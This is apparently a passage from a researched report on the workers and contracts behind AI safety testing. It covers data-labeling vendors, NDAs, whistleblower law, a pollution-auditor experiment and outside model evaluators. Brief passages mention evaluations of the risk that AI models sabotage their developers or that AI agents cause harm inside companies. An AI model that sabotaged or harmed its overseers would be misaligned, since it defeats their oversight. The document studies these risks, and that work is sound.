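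Three Sama employees said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to more than 1,000.

| | Passages per shift | Time for each passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sama's figure | 70 | 7.7 minutes |
| Workers' lower figure | 150 | 3.6 minutes |
| Workers' higher figure | 250 | 2.2 minutes |

At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes to read. At the pace Sama reported, a worker could read every passage and think about it. At the pace the workers reported, they would have had to skim the longest passages unless short ones made up the time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI thus relied on the labels but left Sama to decide how carefully workers could read. Perrigo did not report how accurate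 the labels were, so we can't tell from this case how the pace affected their accuracy.

In February 2022 Sama started a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under US law. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only in additional instructions, after the work had begun. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. The problem arose between the lab and the vendor's management, before the instructions could reach any worker.

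Sama's other large client was Meta. According to Tech-ish, the relationship dates from 2017, and by 2019 Sama's Nairobi office was moderating Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for all of Africa. Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 amid lawsuits and allegations of poor conditions and union busting, and concentrated on labeling data. A case brought by 184 former moderators was still before a Kenyan court in 2026.

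In April 2026 Meta ended its labeling contract with Sama, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Grace, who had worked at Sama for more than a decade, told Arends that managers blamed a Swedish newspaper's investigation of the private footage that Meta's smart glasses record. She said Meta had emptied the workers' queues the night the article came out. Neither company answered Arends's questions.

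Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported on November 9 that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. The company blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors. Losing the Meta contract seven months earlier probably also hurt it. If a lab doubts some of its labels after the vendor that supplied them has closed, it may be unable to find out who assigned them, under which instructions and how fast.

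### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

A vendor that must find many workers quickly may stop checking who they are. In 2025 Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI program that was supposed to supply Google with specialists to train its AI. According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the program between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

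Former contractors said many spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them, and that some whom Scale AI removed came back by disguising their location. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said clients asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled receiving 800 spammers in a single batch of new workers. Memos called for excluding or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule also excludes honest workers, including people who might recognize harms in those countries' languages.

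Scale AI said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivering anything to customers. The documents do show that the company knew about the spam and was trying to remove it, but they don't show how much of it reached Google. If 20% of submissions were spam and Scale AI caught 90% of the spam, about 2.4% of what it delivered would still be spam. If it caught half, the share would be 11%.

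Gibberish is easy to recognize, unlike a "no problem" label from someone who has not read the answer. A vendor with the same weakness in its recruitment could therefore deliver much more bad work to a lab buying safety labels, and neither would notice without planted failures.

Google left Scale AI in 2025, reportedly to keep its plans and data from Meta, a competitor that had agreed to buy 49% of the company. Silva cites reports that Google had provided about $150 million of Scale AI's revenue, or roughly 20%. A month after the Meta deal, Scale AI announced that it was cutting 200 employees and 500 contractors. It told Silva that it remained independent and that Meta's investment was not linked to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

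### The case for vendors

A lab that needs ten cardiologists for six weeks and then 50 Wolof speakers can't easily employ them all itself. Vendors can keep many kinds of workers on their rosters and spread the cost of finding them across clients. GlobalLogic recruited teachers through LinkedIn in 2023 and hired "super raters", most of whom had master's or doctoral degrees, for $20 an hour or more. Fraizer found that by that summer the company was hiring as many as 20 people a week.

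The benefit of hiring specialists depends on what work the vendor gives them. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that people with and without advanced degrees did the same work. In that case, the lab pays for specialist knowledge but gets very little of it in the labels.

Vendors can also train people well when the client insists on it. The raters for BeaverTails came from a vendor and improved after the researchers rejected their early batches. In the AWU-CWA survey, by contrast, only 15% of workers called their training highly effective, and 36% said it was not effective. How closely clients checked the work may explain this difference more than the vendors themselves do.

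Sama said its staff had living wages, medical cover and on-site counseling from licensed practitioners, according to TechTrends KE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026). Freelancers on crowdwork platforms seldom get any of these. Raters with support may be able to read disturbing material attentively for longer. Grace, however, earned about $230 a month before tax, which she said was not really enough, and she pointed out that the counselors had lunch with senior management.

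A vendor can also refuse a job, as Sama did when it canceled its work for OpenAI, whereas an individual rater who objected to the images could have been replaced the next day. But Perrigo reported that after Sama canceled, most of the workers on the project moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs.

Outsiders may find failures that employees overlook. One participant in Ren and colleagues' study said in-house red-teamers know how their colleagues trained a model, so they look for bugs in predictable places and become less creative. One of the outsourced red-teamers said his company recruited unusually aggressive users to work alongside its professionals. These recruits have no loyalty to the product and no reason to share its developers' assumptions, but they still need a manager who will let them keep testing after they find a failure.

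## Confidentiality agreements and whom a worker may tell

A red-teamer whose manager ends a test early may want to tell someone else what the team found, and a rater may want to tell someone about a problem that the form has no field for. Both have probably signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal information about the work.

Labs have good reasons to want NDAs, because evaluators see unreleased models and dangerous material. Critics say the agreements also hide failures from the public and keep workers from helping one another. The evidence consists of a few contracts, legal complaints and workers' testimony. No experiment has compared how many failures raters report under stricter and looser NDAs.

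### NDAs and other limits on speech

An NDA is one of several things that keep workers quiet. Another is a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secret. Employers often put these clauses in severance agreements. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces US workers' right to organize, decided in McLaren Macomb that merely offering a severance agreement with overly broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses is illegal. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew detailed guidance on enforcing the decision, but the decision remains precedent, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026).

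A social media or workplace speech policy controls where workers may talk and what they may talk about. An employer can usually change it without asking workers to sign a new contract.

Workers may also keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs, even when no agreement requires silence. Narrowing an NDA won't help a rater who thinks the vendor doesn't renew the contracts of people who complain.

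### The vendor, the lab and the public

An NDA mainly stops workers from reporting failures to regulators and the public. They can still file ordinary failure reports with the vendor and the lab, since that is their job. If the lab does nothing about a report, the worker can't warn the people who use the chatbot, and outsiders can't check what the lab publishes about its own testing.

A vendor's NDA may also restrict what a worker tells the lab. The worker's agreement is often with the vendor, and if it covers the vendor's operations, the lab counts as an outsider. A rater could then report a dangerous answer through the form but might break the agreement by telling the lab that colleagues were approving answers without reading them. That warning would be far more useful, because it could lead the lab to recheck the whole batch. In the running example, where raters missed 80 of 200 failures,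 one more report of a dangerous answer would correct only one of the 80.

### The contracts of five moderators

Vendors seldom publish their NDAs, and workers don't always have a copy. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues obtained some of these agreements using Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives people the right to ask an organization for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the organization normally has a month to reply. People elsewhere can sometimes use this right if the organization operates in Europe.

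Five former content moderators sent requests to their old employers and helped analyze the replies. Three had worked for Teleperformance, which has its headquarters in Paris, and two for Sama, which had an office in the Netherlands. Both companies first objected that Kenyan law applied. The exchanges lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance made the workers use an online form that did not allow follow-up questions, and once sent a broken link.

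| | Teleperformance (three workers) | Sama (two workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of employment | A contract for one, an appointment letter for another, neither for the third | Contracts for both |
| NDA | None | Both, but one copy at first lacked a page |
| Payslips | A link to a site where none of the three could download them | Some |

Sama's NDA, which was called "mutual", defined confidential information in clause 1 to include information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. Clause 6 extended the duty of secrecy for five years after the contract ended, and clause 7 let the company seek a court order against a worker as well as money. Sama did not give workers copies when it hired them. One worker's copy was missing the page with clauses 4 to 11, so that worker had to ask again to find out how long the agreement lasted and what the company could do about a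 breach.

Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that these agreements serve mainly to hide working conditions and discourage organizing, rather than to protect business secrets. Clause 1 partly supports this conclusion, because a worker who read it literally would think it forbade telling anyone how many items they had to label in an hour. But the clause also covers personal data, which a company has a duty to protect, and the study does not describe any attempt by Sama to enforce the agreement. Two copies from one vendor can't show what raters elsewhere sign, and these workers moderated content rather than testing models.

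The effect of the NDA is also hard to separate from that of insecure work. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year, then for a week, then for three months. One of the five said that with renewal so uncertain, raising a concern had no influence and risked dismissal.

All five had already spoken publicly about their work despite their NDAs. People who were more afraid would probably not have joined the study. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), which drew on workshops with 33 people in the field, participants who agreed to be named had a median of eight years' experience, compared with five for those who stayed anonymous. NDAs and other barriers keep many technology workers from talking openly even to researchers. Published testimony about this work may therefore overrepresent people with secure careers and people who have already lost their jobs.

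### Comparing notes

The Alphabet Workers Union said in 2023 that Google's contract raters were forced to sign NDAs and were discouraged from talking even to Google workers on other teams. CODE-CWA's *Google Raters Participated in Historic Action at Google HQ* quotes a campaigner as saying that punitive NDAs separated workers. Both statements come from campaigns, and neither includes the text of an agreement.

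Keeping raters from talking to one another could hide a rare failure that the guidelines don't mention. Suppose 100 raters label 100 answers each, and 20 of the 10,000 answers contain a new type of harm. About 16 raters will see it once, and about two will see it more than once. Most of those who notice it will probably think it is a fluke. If they could describe odd cases to one another, they might recognize a pattern. The lab could also find the pattern if the rating form had a comment box and somebody read the comments.

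Keeping raters apart while they work can help them catch more failures. In the earlier example, three raters who each noticed 40% of subtle failures caught 78% between them, provided they judged independently. If they always conferred first and adopted one person's view, they would catch 40%. Raters who talk could also warn one another about gold questions. A vendor could preserve most of the raters' independence by letting them talk only after they had submitted their labels, and could make warnings less useful by replacing gold questions often.

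A broad NDA can also stop workers from seeking help outside the company. A rater unsure whether a dose is dangerous might want to ask a friend who is a pharmacist. Some workers fear that their NDA forbids even medical conversations. A content moderator in Colombia, quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation*, had nightmares about the material but was afraid that discussing it in therapy would violate the NDA. The moderator may have been wrong about the agreement, but a worker unsure what it forbids has reason to say nothing.

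### Red-teamers' isolation

Red-teamers may have a greater need to talk. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls red-teaming "interactional labor" because red-teamers help create the disturbing material. The paper argues from earlier research and contains no new data on red-teamers.

Pendse and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and some felt worse about themselves the better they became at the job. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. Those who communicated with her only by text also showed signs of stress, but to a lesser degree.

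According to Pendse and colleagues, NDAs add to the strain of red-teaming. Red-teamers get little public credit for making a product safer, and contract workers risk their income if they speak openly about how the job affects them. This also makes it harder for workers to campaign together for better conditions.

Isolation could plausibly affect failure reports, but the paper does not examine whether it does. A red-teamer who feels ashamed after a successful attack has a reason to avoid the worst subjects or stop early, and the lab would receive fewer reports about those subjects. But Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 generally enjoyed red-teaming, so the effect probably depends on the person and the assignment.

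Pendse and colleagues borrow remedies from other professions. Actors who play violent characters have routines for stepping out of the role and discuss how it felt with the rest of the cast. Red-teamers could do both, and their discussions could include people from other companies. An NDA typically covers the vulnerabilities they find, but may not cover their feelings about finding them. These discussions are a sensible way to reduce isolation, though a red-teamer bound by a clause as broad as Sama's would want written permission first. They wouldn't help with the technical side of the job, since participants still couldn't tell one another which attacks had worked.

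### Stackhouse's letter to the Senate

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a rater for Google through Appen, wrote to US senators holding a hearing on AI. He warned that raters had too little time to check answers and that this could make Google's chatbot dangerous. About two weeks later, on May 31, he and five other raters who had spoken publicly about their working conditions lost their jobs.

The official reason for the firings was "business conditions". Michelle Curtis, another of the six fired raters, objected in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) that the company was urgently hiring at the time and asking their colleagues to work more hours. On June 14 the union filed charges with the NLRB against Google and Appen, alleging retaliation. On June 23 Appen told the raters they would get their jobs back, with back pay.

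Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023) reports that the raters received an unsigned NDA minutes before they were fired. Appen may have meant it as a reminder or a warning, but the union does not say what the NDA contained or whether the raters had ever signed one.

The order of events and the quick reversal suggest retaliation but don't prove it, because a company might also reinstate six people to avoid bad publicity. The NLRB's docket, *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), still listed the charge as open in July 2025, with no ruling.

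Stackhouse had combined a warning about the product with a complaint about working conditions. US labor law protects employees who act together over working conditions, so a rater who wrote to the Senate only about a chatbot recommending dangerous doses would have had a weaker claim under that law. Curtis thought she would not have got her job back if she had acted alone.

The victory did not give the raters lasting security. Google ended its contract with Appen the following March, which was expected to affect at least 2,000 workers, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024). A week after Google announced the cancellation, the union filed another charge, over "coercive rules" at RaterLabs, an Appen subsidiary. The parties settled in July 2025, according to the NLRB's *Raterlabs, Inc* (2024), but the docket does not describe the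 rules.

### The GlobalLogic speech policy

On January 21, 2025, Ricardo Levario and other union members at GlobalLogic used the company's social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, the company announced a new policy for the channels, but accounts of it differ. Fraizer reports that it banned using the channels during working hours. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes the union's complaint, which accuses GlobalLogic of forbidding talk about wages on them while allowing other subjects unrelated to work.

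The difference matters legally because an employer may be able to restrict all conversation during working time, but if it lets employees chat about other personal subjects, it generally has to let them discuss their pay too. In a recording the union shared, a manager encouraged workers to post memes but not anything that "feels negative" to others, and said pay and benefits were subjects for one-on-one conversations.

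Levario then filed an internal whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 the following Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job. He said management told him it was for breaking the policy. Michael Bailey, another rater, recorded a disciplinary meeting and shared the recording in a private union chat. GlobalLogic fired him after a team leader got into the chat and saw the recording.

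The union filed its complaint over Levario's dismissal and the policy on February 18 and amended it in May. The NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) still listed the case as open in December 2025, with no ruling or settlement. For part of that year, the board had too few members to decide cases.

The dispute was about pay, not unreported model failures, but raters who worked from home had few other ways to talk. Faith Frontera, a rater, told HR Grapevine (2025) that the social spaces had made workers feel "less robotic and more human." A rater who wanted to tell colleagues that the guidelines overlooked a dangerous kind of answer would also be posting something negative, and might not trust a manager to distinguish that from a complaint about pay. Still, the policy did not stop workers from talking altogether, since the union's membership tripled after the firings. Some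 workers moved to private chats, where the people who write the guidelines would not see a warning about a model.

### Whom the law protects

Four sets of rules affect whether evaluators can safely speak about their work. US labor law protects discussion of working conditions. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some reports about the most powerful AI models. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects reports of certain breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports about AI across the United States, but it was still a bill in July 2026.

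| | Lab's own employee | Independent contractor | Vendor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labor law | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US bill | Yes | Yes | Against the vendor, but not the lab |

SB 53 leaves out many of the people who do safety testing. The legal research group LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the law protects only employees. Someone who works full-time for one lab on a long contract might still persuade a court that they are really an employee. An older state law may give a vendor's employee in California some protection from the vendor, but only for reporting a breach of the law.

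Even a lab's own staff have only narrow protection when they report a danger that breaks no law. The employee must be responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents. The danger must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. A chatbot that gave bad advice to individual people who mentioned self-harm would not qualify, however many of them it harmed. A lab that retaliates can be fined at most $10,000 per violation, though the employee can also sue.

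California's SB 53 also requires a state channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. A contract rater could use it, but the law would not prevent the vendor from dropping the rater afterwards.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers the self-employed and people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A rater employed by a vendor in Dublin could therefore qualify for protection if they had reasonable grounds to believe that a lab had broken the AI Act, though a harmful answer from a model is not necessarily a breach. The EU's AI Office has set up its own channel for whistleblowers. The directive would probably be of little use to a rater in Nairobi, because national authorities and courts in the EU enforce it.

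The US bill covers independent contractors but defines an employer as whoever pays the worker. Under the bill, GlobalLogic could not punish a rater for telling a member of Congress about a danger that Google had failed to address. But Google would not be the rater's employer, so the rater would have no clear claim against Google if it asked for the rater's removal from the project. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, identify the same gap for staff of independent evaluation organizations, whose agreements with labs may also limit what they publish.

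The bill's wording leaves another gap for vendors' workers. It protects internal reports to a supervisor at the worker's employer, or to someone else there with authority to act. A rater employed by the vendor GlobalLogic who warned Google directly does not seem to have protection, although Google is the company that could fix the model.

Courts and the NLRB might close part of this gap by treating the lab as a second employer. Google has said that GlobalLogic's raters are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet. In April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google and Accenture Flex were joint employers of a group of writers and design analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google can contest the ruling in court, and the ruling doesn't cover raters at other vendors. It also concerns union bargaining, so it would not make Google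 an employer under the whistleblower bill.

Losing a case to a worker would not necessarily deter a large lab, either. The bill offers double back pay, which would be about $44,000 for someone who earned Stackhouse's $14.50 an hour for 29 hours a week and was out of work for a year. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

### Keeping secrets and reporting failures

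If a red-teamer publishes a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, anyone can use it until the lab fixes the flaw. A rater who judges real conversations may see users' medical problems or other private details. Competitors would like to know what an unreleased model can do. Labs would share less with evaluators, and might hire fewer of them, if they couldn't trust evaluators to keep this information private.

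Vendors can leak confidential information too. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Scale AI had exposed sensitive data about clients, including Meta and xAI, in public Google Docs. But a vendor's carelessness does not justify letting its workers publish everything.

These reasons justify secrecy about prompts, outputs, users and unreleased products, but not about pay, time limits or the number of tasks in a shift, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether an evaluation was careful. An NDA could list what the worker must keep secret and state that the worker may discuss everything else. Apple accepted a limit of this kind in April 2025, when it agreed in a settlement not to enforce the definition of "proprietary information" in its employees' confidentiality agreement (Bloomberg Law, *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal*, 2025).

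A worker also has to know about such exceptions. The US bill would stop employers from using an NDA to take away a whistleblower's rights, but a rater who had never heard of the law might still obey the agreement. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to forbid agreements that could reasonably be understood to restrict protected reports, whether or not a company enforces them. They model this ban on a rule that already protects people who report securities violations to US regulators.

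*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, adapted from computer security and intended mainly for independent researchers. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise legal protection to researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to other companies that the flaw might affect. The people who could fix a dangerous prompt would then learn of it without it immediately becoming public. But a vendor's rater might still breach an NDA by filing a report, unless the lab's contract with the vendor expressly allowed it.

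Workers who aren't sure whether a finding is serious need advice before they report it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets people inside AI companies ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. It could help a red-teamer decide whether a general type of behavior is dangerous, but it would be less useful to a rater whose question depends on the exact words of a model's answer.

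A lab could deal with many of these problems by giving vendors' workers a direct way to reach it. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel for certain employees, to send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and to inform the board every quarter. If a lab opened a similar channel to raters and red-teamers, and required vendors to exempt these reports from their NDAs, workers could report rushed labeling as well as dangerous answers without making anything public. The lab would have to pay people to read the messages, many of which would probably be about wages or confusing guidelines. It would also have to keep the vendor from finding out who wrote them, which would be difficult on a small project where only one rater had seen the reported answer.

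## When the company being tested pays the evaluator

Labs also ask outside firms and nonprofits to test a whole model and report their own conclusions. Regulators and the public may give these reports more weight than the lab's account of its own testing because outsiders wrote them. But the lab often pays the evaluator and usually controls access to the model. An evaluator that hopes to work with the lab again has a reason to soften an unwelcome conclusion, like a vendor that hopes to keep its contract.

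The best evidence on this problem comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. There is no comparable experiment on AI evaluators, and most public information about their contracts comes from the labs and the evaluators themselves.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator can be independent of a lab in some respects and dependent on it in others. If the lab chooses the evaluator, it can look for a lenient one. If the lab pays, it can link the fee to the result or offer too little to cover careful work. If the lab controls access, it can decide how many days the evaluator gets, which version of the model the evaluator tests, and whether the evaluator can switch off the safeguards or read the model's reasoning. An evaluator with two days and a restricted model may honestly report that it found no problems. If the lab controls publication, it can cut a passage or block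 the whole report. And if the lab decides whether to hire the evaluator again, it can punish a harsh report without reducing the fee.

A promise that the fee won't depend on the results removes only part of the evaluator's financial incentive to go easy on the lab. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $100,000 on a test and hopes to test the lab's next five models on the same terms. If a harsh report lowers its chance of getting that work from 90% to 60%, the report costs the firm $150,000 in expected profit (30% of $500,000), which is more than it earns from the current test.

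### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed several of these terms at once for real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. A plant in the study's category hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

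The court had included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported for what they were paid.

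The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for new terms in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool that the researchers had raised, so the plant paid nothing.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
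- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants on the old terms, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The figures for the new terms follow from the paper's regression estimates.

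| | Within the legal limit, according to auditors | Within the legal limit, according to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old terms | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New terms | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old terms, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut this share by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, their detection rate rose from 35% to 86%.

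The readings for airborne particles suggest that auditors on the old terms invented many of their numbers. These auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The rechecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors on the new terms still put 39% of plants in that range, compared with 14% in the rechecks, so some false reporting continued.

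Firms that worked under both sets of terms at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new terms. The improvement therefore did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme. These firms could already do honest audits, but their usual contracts gave them little reason to.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms, mostly because they released less water pollution. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly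 over.

Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### Which change made the difference

Each plant on the new terms got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the common pool, the higher fee and the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. An auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money without doing better work unless someone checked it. Rechecks would be a weak deterrent if plants could still reward auditors known for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would still have to skimp on it.

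Pay for accuracy began a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants on the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the trend and with the other plants. But the researchers did not randomize this change, so something else at the start of the second year could have contributed. Rechecks also seem to have mattered. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate at plants on the old terms, perhaps because they realized that rechecks could happen there too.

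A government that copied only one part of the package might not get the same results. For example, a rule that fees must not depend on findings would still let the plant choose the auditor, set a low fee and decide whom to hire next year.

### From factories to AI models

AI evaluators probably face pressure to please the client too, but the client's interests are more mixed. Gujarat plants bought audits because the law required them. A lab may not know what its model can do, and if an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw, the lab can fix it before release. The lab therefore has good reason to want an accurate private report, even if it would prefer a lenient public one. The Gujarat result is more relevant to reports that the lab will publish or send to a regulator.

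The experiment also depended on measurements that others could check. A second team could test for the same pollutant at the same outlet, and the law set a limit. Some AI tests can be checked in nearly the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model could not break into a particular test server, another team can repeat the attempt. This is even easier to do with a model than with a factory, because a lab can save an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

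Other failures are a matter of judgment, as when the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues applied different standards to the same chatbot responses. The law sets limits for few of these failures, and labs mostly set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator that wants to please the lab can choose easier tests, stop early or describe a worrying result as inconclusive, all without inventing a number. Repeating the tests would not reveal an attack that the evaluator never tried. Rechecks like those in Gujarat would therefore be less effective against leniency in AI evaluation, even if the incentive to be lenient were just as strong.

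Reputation may protect AI evaluations better than it protected the audits. Dozens of little-known firms competed for work in Gujarat, whereas only a few organizations test the leading AI models, and a public mistake could ruin one of them. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but they point to US finance as a warning that concentration is not enough. They cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

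Accurate reports also help only if someone acts on them. The plants cleaned up because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. A lab may fix a problem without such a threat, especially one that customers would notice. But if fixing the problem would delay a profitable launch and nobody would penalize the lab for leaving it, a more honest evaluation might not make the model safer.

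### The terms evaluators have disclosed

METR, a US nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, has published more about its terms than most evaluators. According to its website, it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it does not accept payment for its evaluations. It does accept free access and tokens (credits for using the models), which it also uses for its research and engineering.

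METR avoids financial pressure from fees by refusing payment, but it still needs the labs' cooperation. If a lab withdrew the free access it gives METR, METR could lose support for its other research as well as the chance to test the lab's next model. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement because anyone can download them, but it lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships.

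OpenAI pays some outside testers and described its approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI provides funding or subsidized computing and never ties payment to whether the results are favorable. It reviews drafts only to remove confidential or risky information. These are good terms, but OpenAI can still choose whom to invite back.

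Evaluators' access to models has improved since the earliest tests. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested an early version of GPT-4. The center warned that it could not reliably judge the risks of the released model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (extra training that can bring out hidden abilities). *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* repeats this warning, describes METR's early evaluations as informal pilots, and calls for formal arrangements with commitments on access. By 2025, OpenAI was giving outside assessors both early versions and the final launch candidates of its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The assessors included METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

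A short test can make a model seem less capable than it is. In 2024, METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1, too little time to resolve the model's spurious failures, many of which looked fixable. METR could not put a confident upper limit on what the model could do, and it properly made that uncertainty public. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks and fails another 30 only because of faulty test software. An evaluator who runs out of time to fix the software will report a success rate of 40%, when the true figure is 70%. An honest evaluator can thus make a model look safer than it is, much as an honest rater can give poor ratings when the task is too long for the time limit.

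Labs also influence what evaluators publish. After METR released its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed following OpenAI's review. METR had cut details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review was reasonable for a public report that was not meant as formal oversight. Readers can't check the removed text, but a list like this shows them what kind of evidence is missing.

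For a broader report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve non-public evidence for release, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary. METR probably learned more this way than it could have from public models. But a company can approve the reassuring evidence and withhold the rest. An evaluator can partly guard against this by refusing to publish a conclusion that the approved evidence doesn't support.

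METR has also reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw the unredacted text and agreed with the report's conclusions, but said its review differed from an independent assessment because Anthropic had chosen the evidence and written the argument.

Labs have legitimate reasons to restrict outside testers. OpenAI reported in 2026 that Irregular, one of its cybersecurity testers, had incorrectly set up a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet, so the models could get online. Stricter security could prevent such accidents, but each restriction also gives the lab more control over what the evaluator can try. Listing the restrictions in the report helps readers judge whether the tests were still realistic.

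### The FRONTIER Act

Most of these terms are voluntary. The main US proposal to regulate them is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

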